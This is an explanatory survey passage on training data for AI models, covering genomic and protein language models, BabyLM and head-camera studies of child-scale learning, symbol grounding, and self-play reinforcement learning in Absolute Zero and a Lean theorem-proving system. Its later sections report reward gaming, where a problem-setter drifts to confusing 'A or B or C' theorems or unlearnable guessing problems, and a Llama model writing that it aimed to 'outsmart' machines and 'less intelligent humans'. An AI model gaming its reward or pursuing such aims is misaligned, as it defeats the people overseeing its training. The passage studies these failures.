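*LAMBDA*, an independent benchmark, found that this feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. After some processing, the feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained to find prophages from Evo 2's internal activity scored 0.680. In *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, such features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activity in 42 of 55 tests. These features do match known biology, but one that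 works well in some genomes may not be reliable in others.

### Which sequences people keep

Evolution wrote the sequences, but people decide which organisms to sequence and which results to train on. Sequence databases are imbalanced, as collections of web images are, with a few kinds of protein very common and most rare. Rives and colleagues reduced the imbalance by grouping proteins that were at least 50% identical and sampling evenly from the groups. This raised their results on contact prediction from 22.0% to 36.3%. Prediction error also fell, but they took the test proteins from the same kind of groups, so the contact results are better evidence.

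This grouping is a light form of curation, since nobody has to judge which proteins are interesting. Evo 2 involved more curation. Its designers describe their data as a "highly curated genomic atlas", and they gave extra weight to the regions around genes in the first stage of training.

Evo 2's training data also excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Although the model trained on trillions of bases from other organisms, it predicted these viruses' genomes poorly. Its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses, and when it generated such proteins, the results were close to random.

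Adding sequences without balancing them helps less reliably. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models of one design, each trained on a public database as it stood in a different year from 2011 to 2024. It measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best model averaged only 0.38, and agreement fell between 2018 and 2021 while the database grew by a billion sequences. New entries increasingly resembled old ones. Later databases tended to improve results for proteins with many known relatives, while results for proteins with few were weaker or declined.

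Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models haven't reached saturation, the point where more data stops helping. The evidence is thin because each year has only one training run, so some of the ups and downs may be chance, and an irregular curve is a poor guide to what comes next. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) gives a more optimistic view, because prediction loss falls along a power law as models grow and even heavily trained models still seem undertrained. Both can be right, since a model can keep getting better at predicting residues that have little to do with whether a protein works. *ProtLingo* (2026) proposes a more efficient design, but reports that larger conventional models generally scored highest in its own comparison.

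Laboratory labels made a bigger difference than extra years of sequences. When Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple model to measurements of 10% of the mutations in each experiment, agreement on the rest rose to 0.52. That figure overstates the benefit of the labels, because different mutations at the same position could fall on both sides of the split. For one well-studied bacterial enzyme, sequences alone improved agreement from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the 14 databases. Fitting to a single earlier experiment gave about 0.6 regardless of which database the network had trained on, but the experiments covered nearly the same mutations, so the fitting data already included measurements of most of the mutations being tested.

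## Learning from what one child sees and hears

Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion DNA bases, and large language models train on trillions of words. A child learns to talk from a few tens of millions of words, so some people object that gradient descent needs far too much data. Children also hear many words while looking at the things those words name, so some object that a network trained on text alone can't know what its words refer to. Researchers can test both objections by training a network on roughly what a child gets, as text or as video from cameras children wear on their heads.

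### Counting a child's words

Estimates of how many words children hear agree fairly well. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to a million words a month, with 30 to 40 million by age three as an approximate upper limit. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives a similar total for ages one to five. Eight hours a day for four years is 11,680 hours. At 3,600 words an hour, the average in one set of recordings of young children, that comes to about 42 million words.

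The organisers of BabyLM, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, compare children with Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind presented in 2022. They put its training data at 1.4 trillion words, well over 10,000 for every word that a 13-year-old has heard, though DeepMind counted tokens, so the number of words is somewhat lower. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), current models typically train on trillions of words, and each trillion is 25,000 times the 40 million that a three-year-old might have heard.

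These ratios compare learners that end up knowing different things. A large language model also learns law, chemistry and several programming languages, while a child also has sight, touch and people who respond. A fairer test is to train a network on as many words as a child hears and see what it learns.

### A hundred million words of text

BabyLM has run every year since 2023. Its Strict track allows 100 million words of training text, and Strict-Small allows 10 million. A model may go over the text about ten times, so *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives total exposure limits of a billion words for Strict and 100 million for Strict-Small.

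The organisers supply a standard collection, though entrants may build their own. In the 2025 version, 29 million words came from speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. About two-fifths of the collection is writing, which toddlers can't read. People chose every source, so BabyLM can show how much text a network needs but not whether the text needs curating.

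The latest complete round is the third, which Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe. This table compares the winner on language tasks in each of three tracks with the best of the organisers' own models, the baselines:

| Track | Winning method | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fills in hidden words over several passes (a diffusion model) | 58.4 | 63.0 |
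| Strict-Small | Hides the words that the model finds hardest to predict | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Interaction | Learns from a larger model's marks for its stories | 54.4 | 54.1 |

In the Strict track, no new entry beat the best baseline, which used GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning method. GPT-BERT trains one network both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. The winner of the Interaction track used a Llama model as its teacher. That model had trained on far more text than BabyLM allows, but this text doesn't count toward the winner's word limit. Many entrants tried giving their models easier text first, but the most successful methods changed the training objective or the network's design.

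The models did best at grammar. BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and tests which the model assigns a higher probability. Some models trained on 100 million words scored close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. The models scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing on EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world in a similar way. They also did worse than people on a set of tasks that includes judging whether one sentence follows from another. Askari and colleagues tested whether such models can detect when a speaker breaks the norms of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

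Some of BabyLM's tests require training each model further on labelled examples of the task. Charpentier and colleagues looked into prompting the models with these tasks instead, but gave this up because models trained on so little data couldn't reliably learn from their prompts. Earlier research found that the circuits behind this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

The data objection is therefore wrong about much of English grammar, which a network can learn from about as many words as a young teenager has heard. The objection is much stronger for knowledge of the world and for handling a new task without further training.

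The fourth round is part of a workshop at the EMNLP 2026 conference, and its final results are not out yet. It adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, and lets entrants in the main tracks use images or a teacher model. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on the 6 May leaderboard was 80.75%. This interim score is not evidence that the contest has closed the remaining gaps.

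### Why children speed up

The total number of words hides another difference, which is that children get more out of each word as they grow. Frank studied repeated vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the probability that a child says a particular word depends on the child's ability $\theta$ and the word's difficulty $\delta$:

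$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}},\qquad \theta(t)=\xi+\kappa\log(t/a_0)+\log H.$$

Here $t$ is the child's age, $a_0$ is a reference age, $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. If an hour of speech is worth the same at every age, $\kappa$ is 1. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Between 12 and 24 months, a child's age doubles, which adds $\kappa\log 2$ to $\theta$. If the child has a 1% chance of saying a word at 12 months, the chance at 24 months is only 2% with $\kappa = 1$ but 94% with $\kappa = 10.6$.

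Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and measured how quickly they learned to predict each word. Their equivalent of $\kappa$ stayed close to 1, even when he trained a separate model to completion on each of several increasingly large samples. Repeated passes through the same text therefore don't explain the result.

The children's figures count words that parents have heard them say, while the models' figures measure prediction in text. Some of the children's acceleration may therefore come from getting better at speaking. But the difference between children and models is very large, and it suggests that adding more text of the same kind won't make a standard language model learn like a two-year-old.

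### Vision from a head camera

Head-camera video has blur, clutter and long stretches of floor, unlike most training photographs. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used the SAYCam collection for visual learning. SAYCam has about 500 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, who wore a camera for an hour or two a week. Its successor, BabyView, is larger and still growing.

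In a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Orhan and Lake trained networks without labels on 200 hours of one child's SAYCam video. On average, the best networks performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. They also learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. That is a good result for so little video, but the 30% gap is consistent with the earlier evidence that selecting images helps these methods a lot.

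*Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) got further by changing the task. Its network was trained on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of a child's waking life. The network receives one complete video frame and a tenth of the patches from another frame a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame already shows what everything looks like, so the patches from the second mainly show what has moved.

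The researchers can then use the trained network to find objects without labelled outlines. Given a picture of a cup on a table, they shift one small patch of the cup and have the network predict the rest of the picture. It predicts that the rest of the cup moves with the patch while the table stays still, so the pixels that move belong to the cup. This method did about as well as some networks trained on human-drawn outlines, but not as well as SAM2, which was trained with far more human annotation.

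The network could also judge which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It compared two views of the scene, as a person does with two eyes, which gave it an advantage over most of the models it beat, since they saw only one. A label-trained model with two views did better. On a test of hands pushing and lifting objects, the network scored close to 100% in almost every category, but Aw and colleagues designed that test themselves. The test was also fairly lenient, because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true outcome than the starting frame was.

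Training on only 132 hours of video from a single child, about two weeks of waking time spread over 21 months, gave similar results on most tasks. The network also did about as well when it saw the video once, in order of the child's age. However, its abilities are limited to very short stretches of time. It can't keep track of an object that goes out of sight, and it doesn't learn what anything is called.

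The design of the task mattered a lot. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames, performance fell substantially. V-JEPA 2's method did well on the physics test after training on internet video but not after training on BabyView.

### Evolution and cheap simulation as replies

Critics object that neural networks need far more data than a child does. Defenders often reply that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. They argue that a fair comparison would also count the experience of the child's ancestors, since part of a network's long training corresponds to what evolution did for the child.

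This is partly right, but the genome limits how much evolution can pass on. Human DNA has about three billion bases, which is 750 megabytes at two bits each, while trillions of words of text take up several terabytes. No genome contains the vocabulary of English. But evolution can pass on a good design for learning. Aw and colleagues suggest that it supplies a small, fixed scaffold (a network structure, a learning rule and ways of reading out the results) and that experience supplies the rest.

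If so, part of the objection still holds. On this reply, children learn efficiently because of a design that ordinary networks lack, and someone or something still has to find that design. In Aw and colleagues' system, people chose the masking and wrote the procedures for finding objects and judging depth. The researchers point out that an automated search might find such structure instead, which would be consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson, but they haven't shown this.

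Frank's results pose another problem for the reply. A fixed head start would increase $\xi$ but leave $\kappa$ at 1, so it would not explain the acceleration. Evolution would have to provide something that changes during childhood, such as a maturing memory or an ability to use known words to learn new ones. Both are plausible, but they are more specific than the claim that the child has a prior.

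The other common reply, that simulated experience is so quick and cheap to generate that it doesn't matter how much a network needs, holds only for some tasks. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games of Go in three days, and 9,500 simulated years of driving cost less than $8,000. But having more examples doesn't help a network learn more from each one, and examples of much of what children learn aren't easy to generate. No simulator can work out from rules alone that English speakers call a cup "cup". Computation can supply universal structure, but facts like this have to come from people who speak the language.

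### Harnad's dictionary and the octopus

A network could learn efficiently from text and still not know what any of it is about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which concerned programs that manipulate symbols by rule. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Such a program handles symbols only by their shape.
2. The shapes are arbitrary. Nothing about the string "horse" resembles a horse or connects to one.
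3. Defining a symbol with other symbols leads only to more symbols. A person who knew no language couldn't learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.
4. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them, unless something other than symbols connects some of them to the world.

Harnad thought the senses could provide the connection, and neural networks might help. A network could learn which images go with "horse" and which go with "stripes". Someone could then explain "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and the system could recognise a zebra without ever having seen one.

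Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They use "form" for the marks and sounds of language, and define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model trained only on text receives only form.
2. Meaning relates form to communicative intentions, which usually concern things outside language.
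3. Form on its own doesn't contain enough information to work out that relation.
4. Therefore a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

They illustrate the third premise with a story. Two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, which works for small talk. When A describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send back praise, but it couldn't build one. When a bear attacks and A, who has only some sticks, asks for advice, the octopus can't help.

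The argument depends almost entirely on its third premise, which the bear example now supports only weakly. The story seems to predict that a system trained only on text couldn't give sensible advice about a bear attack, but language models can. They learn from the many things people have written about bears, sticks and self-defence, whereas the two castaways had mostly exchanged small talk. Bender and Koller can still reply that a model with enough text imitates good advice without knowing what a bear is, but then it is hard to say what observation would count against them.

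### Meaning from relations, and from history

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the second premise, or at least deny that it covers everything important about meaning. Many words, such as "justice" and "unicorn", don't refer to an object anyone could point to. Two phrases can also refer to the same thing but differ in meaning, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" do for Venus. Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. To understand "mortgage", for example, a person needs to connect it with houses, debt and repayment. Text contains a great deal of information about such relations. They conclude that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to decide whether it has meanings, and that knowing it trained on text isn't enough.

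Defining concepts by their relations to one another works well for "mortgage" but less well for "red". A model could know that red is closer to orange than to blue, that blood is red, and that people associate red with danger, yet be unable to pick out a red ball. The relations among concepts can be correct even if nothing links the concepts to the things people talk about, which was Harnad's complaint about the dictionary.

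Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept that a link to the world is necessary but argue that some language models already have one. They distinguish several kinds of grounding, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) lists as referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They consider referential grounding central. A model has it when its internal states are about particular things in the world. On their view, this depends on the right causal history. People wrote the training text in response to real things, and further training on human feedback can then favour states that represent those things correctly. They add that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

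*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that they avoid saying whether such a model understands anything, and questions what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Their reply is also limited for networks without human data, because the causal history runs through people who saw the world and wrote about it, and people who rated the answers. A model trained only on programs that another network wrote would have no such history.

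### One child's video and speech

Researchers can test part of Harnad's proposal by checking whether a network learns to connect words with things it sees. In a 2024 *Science* paper, Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues did this with 61 hours of video from one child in SAYCam. They paired about 37,500 transcribed utterances, spoken to or around the child, with frames from the same moments.

Their model has two parts. A vision network, which had trained without labels on this child's video, turns a frame into a vector $v$. A simple language network gives every word a vector and averages the vectors in an utterance to get $u$, so it ignores word order. Training moves matching pairs together and mismatched ones apart. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, give the loss for matching frames to utterances as

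$$L_{\text{frame}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)},$$

with $\tau = 0.07$. The full loss averages this with a second term that matches utterances to frames.

Suppose one frame shows a ball, and the batch contains "look at the ball", "time for your nap" and "where's the cat", with similarities to the frame of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.16. The model gives the correct utterance a probability of 0.73, and the loss for this frame is 0.32. Gradient descent moves the frame's vector and those of "look", "at", "the" and "ball" closer together. "Look", "at" and "the" also occur with many other pictures, which cancels out most of their effect. Over thousands of pairs, "ball" ends up close to pictures of balls, a process psychologists call cross-situational learning.

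To test the model, the researchers gave it a word and four frames from the child's videos, one of which showed the thing named. It picked the right frame 61.6% of the time over 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, which had trained on a vast number of captioned web images, scored only 66.7% on the same test. Some categories, such as floor and hand, are ambiguous because almost any frame might contain part of one, and CLIP did poorly on both.

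The model did less well on new images, with an accuracy of about 35% on photographs of 64 kinds of object from outside the child's home. Some of what it learned was probably specific to this child's toys and rooms. Background may also have helped in the first test, since a kitchen is a good clue to several kitchen words.

Vong and Lake then checked whether the main result depended on one child or one set of videos. With automatic transcripts, a model trained on the original videos scored 56.9% on the 22 categories. One trained only on other videos from the same child scored 57.1%, so its score can't have come from memorizing the test frames. Training on all the child's video, about 3.5 times the original amount, raised the score only to 63.2%. On a harder set of 41 categories, the best models for the three SAYCam children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The researchers watched some of the third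 child's videos and noticed that the parents were often talking to each other about something the camera couldn't see.

These results count against a strong form of the grounding objection, the claim that a network could never connect words with things unless people built in the connection. They don't refute Bender and Koller, whose conclusion is about models trained only on text. Picking one picture out of four is also only a small part of knowing what a word means.

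### What better eyes add

Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, repeated the experiment with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children in BabyView. They varied the vision network, kept the word-learning method the same, and tested the models on photographs of 60 common objects. With a DINOv3 network trained on internet images, the model scored 81.6%. With networks trained only on BabyView, it scored above chance but far lower than with DINOv3 at every amount of data.

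The internet-trained networks still did better when Frank and colleagues tested the models on frames from children's own videos, so a mismatch between home video and tidy photographs doesn't explain the gap. The BabyView networks could also sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly. They had difficulty during word learning, when they had to pick out the named object from a cluttered room.

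The 81.6% therefore depends on DINOv3's curated training images. Labels also played a small part, because Frank and colleagues used photographs of 117 other kinds of object to choose which stage of training to keep. Their result shows that a child's experience contains enough information for a learner that already sees well to learn many nouns. Nobody has yet shown that a network can learn to see that well from the same video.

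Most of what the child hears also doesn't help with learning nouns. Frank and colleagues used Gemini, a commercial AI model, to identify utterances that referred to something visible, and it selected about 10%. Human checks suggest the true share of such utterances is nearer 16%. Training on only the selected utterances gave 88.8% accuracy, better than training on everything, and removing them from the full set sharply reduced accuracy. But Gemini could select them only because it had already learned what the words meant. A child has to find them some other way, perhaps by following the speaker's gaze. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the learner first pick out possible objects and follow them over a few seconds, then match the utterance to whichever fits best. That would help when the named thing appears slightly before or after its name is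 spoken.

The study also offers some evidence for Piantadosi and Hill's view. Frank and colleagues compared the learned similarities between nouns with adults' ratings of how related they are. The correlation reached 0.31 for the model trained on vision and speech, and 0.45 for a model that learned only which words occur in the same utterances. Relations between words evidently carry a lot of what people know about nouns, even in speech to toddlers. Vision still added something after the researchers accounted for the word-only model. Relatedness ratings favour word-only models to some extent, since "spoon" and "soup" are related without looking alike.

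The model's progress differs from a child's. It starts connecting words with objects after very little data and then improves gradually. One-year-olds have been awake for more hours than the training set contains, but they recognise few of the test words. They then improve very fast in their second year.

### What the child does and what adults say

A model trained on this video receives still frames in random order, many times each. It can't act by picking up a ball, turning it over, or pointing at something and waiting to hear its name. Cross-situational learning also works much better for concrete nouns than for verbs, because learning a verb usually requires some understanding of how a sentence works.

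The model does benefit from the child's actions, because the camera moves with the child's head. When the child walks over to the dog and leans in, the dog fills the frame, so the child has done some of the selection that a photographer does for ImageNet. Handling objects may help too. *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play* (Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues, 2023) found that training networks to represent different views of a handled object in the same way improved their ability to classify images. A robot that learned from its own camera would have to produce such views itself.

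The larger human input comes from the adults around the child. A parent who says "ball" while the child looks at a ball has labelled that moment, although nobody meant to train a network with it. The data is human-made, but the recordings are mostly uncurated. The results for the third SAYCam child show the effect of having fewer of these accidental labels.

Children may need less of this help than the models do. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, studied Tseltal infants, whose families seldom speak to them directly. The infants knew common nouns, and also greetings that they could only have learned by overhearing others. But *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* cites studies of hearing children with deaf parents as evidence that exposure alone isn't enough to learn a language.

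## Language models that set their own problems and have the answers checked

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues train one language model both to write short programming problems and to solve them. A Python interpreter checks the answers by running the programs, so people don't have to supply them, as they would for a question like what English speakers call a cup. Because the model is already pretrained, the experiment tests whether it can improve further when no person chooses its problems.

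The method is a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a separate program, the verifier, marks each answer right or wrong. People normally supply the problems and correct answers, often by the thous

ands.

### Three kinds of Python problem

Each problem combines a program, an input and the output that the program returns for it. Suppose the program sorts a list, the input is [3, 1, 2] and the output is [1, 2, 3]. The model practises three tasks:

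- Deduction: given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Abduction: given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [2, 3, 1] would also count as correct.
- Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on further inputs that the model hasn't seen.

To set a deduction or abduction problem, the model reads a few of its earlier problems and writes a different one. The interpreter runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden software package, or gives a different output on a second run. For an induction problem, the model takes a program it wrote earlier and adds new inputs and a description. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it.

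As a solver, the model earns 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.5 for a wrong one. As a proposer, it earns a reward that depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1,\\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A problem earns 0 if the solver never gets it right, because the solver has no success to learn from. It also earns 0 if the solver always gets it right, because the solver has nothing left to learn from it. A problem with a solve rate of 0.25 earns 0.75.

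The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost never gets right, not to problems of moderate difficulty, as Zhao and colleagues say. Suppose a program scrambles its input and returns a number from 0 to 7, and the solver can't follow the calculation. A random guess is right one time in eight, so the problem gets a reward of 0.875 although the solver learns nothing from it, which makes it a milder version of the noisy television. The repeat run doesn't catch this, because the program returns the same number each time.

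### Gains by starting model

Zhao and colleagues averaged each model's scores on standard programming and mathematics tests. The last column of this table gives the best result in their comparison for a model that began from the same point and then trained on problems people had curated:

| Starting model | Before | After Absolute Zero | After curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
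| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 | – |

The paper's main claim is that its best model with seven billion weights scored 50.4, 1.8 points above the best model trained on curated problems, but those two models had different starting points. In two of the three comparisons with a shared starting point, the model trained on curated problems did better. In the third, both models started from the Coder model, which had trained on extra code, and the one trained on self-set problems did much better.

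The most surprising gain was in mathematics. The seven-billion-parameter Coder model practised only on code, yet its average score rose by 15.2 points on mathematics tests and 5.0 on programming tests. Models trained on curated programming problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. However, the Coder model started from a low mathematics score of 23.9, so it had more room to improve.

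The models also developed habits that nobody had specified. On abduction problems, they tried one input after another until the output matched, and on induction problems they often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their programs. The Llama model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues see such outputs as a reason for people to keep overseeing this kind of training.

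### Why "zero data" is disputed

The "zero data" in the title refers only to the reinforcement learning stage, and several results suggest that much of the model's final ability came from pretraining on human text and code.

The gains depended heavily on the starting model. They grew with size among the Coder models and were smallest for Llama. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had further training to follow requests, scored 46.7 on the same tests, almost exactly the score Absolute Zero reached starting from the ordinary version. Training the proposer made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for problems, the average fell from 46.8 to 45.4, so the model could evidently write useful problems already.

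A comment in the LessWrong thread *absolute zero alpha zero for llm* cites a study that repeated just one or two problems for up to 2,000 training steps and got results close to those from thousands of problems. If so few problems are enough, the gains may not come from generating an endless supply. The training may instead be teaching the model to use what it has already learned.

Poesia and colleagues avoided this dispute in *Learning Formal Mathematics from Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) by leaving out the pretrained language model. Their agent starts with only the axioms of a formal system. One part proposes conjectures, another tries to prove them, and reinforcement learning trains both. As with AlphaZero, people supply a set of rules and an exact way to judge success. The drawback is that the agent starts without any of the mathematics people have already worked out, while Absolute Zero's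 models had read a lot of it.

### Success over many attempts

If reinforcement learning only teaches a model to use what it knows, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this. (Several of them also worked on *Absolute Zero*.) They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

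$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve on its first attempt while solving fewer problems overall:

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and questions about images. After reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, the models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the models from before that training overtook them. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share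 solved at least once in 256 attempts fell steadily.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. Raising the trained model's randomness to match the base model's didn't close the gap.

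By contrast, distillation (training on a stronger model's worked solutions) raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given, so the model had apparently learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning, as practised on these models, mostly made correct answers more reliable. A chess model that always picks the move its weak teachers play most often improves in a similar way. The result is weaker evidence of a limit on what such training can do. An untrained Go network gives some probability to every legal move, so with enough attempts it would eventually play a perfect game, yet AlphaGo Zero still learned from self-play. Yue and colleagues accept that enough random typing would solve any problem, but reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. Even so, finding the one correct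 answer among a thousand requires a verifier, which many users don't have.

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. Giving the model 32 attempts at each training problem instead of 8 helped slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports improvements in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method identifies problems near or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. The new ways of solving problems come from the teacher, so this result supports the distillation result more than it refutes the original finding.

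A much longer self-play run provides a better reply.

### Why problem-setters drift

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The goal is to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. One copy of the model, the Conjecturer, writes easier theorems related to the targets. Another, the Solver, tries to prove both the targets and the Conjecturer's theorems.

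Earlier self-play systems tend to stop improving in long runs. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to rewards that, like Absolute Zero's, depend only on how often the solver succeeds. When they trained their own Conjecturer on such a reward, it increasingly produced long, convoluted theorems. Eventually, more than 80% of its theorems had conclusions that listed alternatives, such as "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion became almost ten times as long as a target's.

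Such theorems probably earn reward because they are confusing. The Solver can prove "A or B or C" by proving just one of the three, so an easy statement can be hidden among several irrelevant ones. The Solver finds the easy one on some attempts and misses it on others, so the theorem gets an intermediate solve rate, which earns the Conjecturer a good reward. This drifting Conjecturer produced far more usable training problems than the full system, but the Solver proved fewer targets. The paper on Self-play SWE-RL had warned about this kind of failure.

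### The Guide

The remedy is a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which scores each new theorem. Its score combines relevance to the target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4) and redundancy (1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions, 0 if not):

$$R_{\text{guide}}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\bigr).$$

A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the score 0. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by $1-s$, where $s$ is again the solve rate, except that the multiplier is 0 for theorems the Solver never proves and for the easiest 30% in each round.

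Suppose a theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions, and the Solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The Guide gives it 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the reward is 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. A theorem with a convoluted set of alternatives in its conclusion, but the same relevance and solve rate, gets no reward if the Guide rates its complexity at 4. With the Guide, the Conjecturer's theorems stayed about as long as the target theorems, and a similarly small share had alternatives in their conclusions.

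The Guide doesn't learn during the run. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will need a Guide that learns, because the kinds of theorem that help will change as the Solver improves.

### Results on the 3,323 targets

In each round, the Solver made eight attempts at every target and at every new theorem. Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved once any attempt in any round succeeded. They fitted a curve to the number of solved targets to estimate where it would level off. The estimate for self-play was 7% higher than the estimate for the best reinforcement learning they could run on the targets alone.

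Reinforcement learning alone failed to solve 1,346 of the targets in four million attempts. Self-play solved almost 10% of those in eight million attempts, twice as many, but it had been making progress on them from the start. The full system also solved more targets than repeated sampling without any training. This bears on Yue and colleagues' question, because repeated sampling shows what the starting model can solve given many attempts. Long self-play can evidently solve more, at least in a field with an exact verifier. The starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning in Lean, so the gain is relative to that model, not to an ordinary base model.

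After about 200 rounds, the system with seven billion weights had solved more of the target theorems than a related model with 671 billion weights. The smaller model had around 1,600 attempts at each theorem and learned from its successes, while the larger one had only four attempts and no training on them. The method is an impressive way to solve a given list of theorems, but the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model is better at mathematics in general.

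The Guide probably helped, but only slightly. The fitted final level was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and refitting the curve to random halves of the data typically moved the estimate by about 1.1 points. The system with the Guide was, however, ahead throughout the run. Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved targets mattered more. Without the targets or the Guide, the Conjecturer wrote many difficult theorems, but the Solver did no better than with reinforcement learning alone.

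Keeping the Conjecturer fixed also prevents drift. When AlphaProof, the system in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains on a particular problem, an unchanging Gemini model writes the related problems. In Bailey and colleagues' version of this approach, the Solver did better than with reinforcement learning alone, but it soon mastered everything the fixed Conjecturer tended to write and solved fewer targets than it did even with a drifting Conjecturer.

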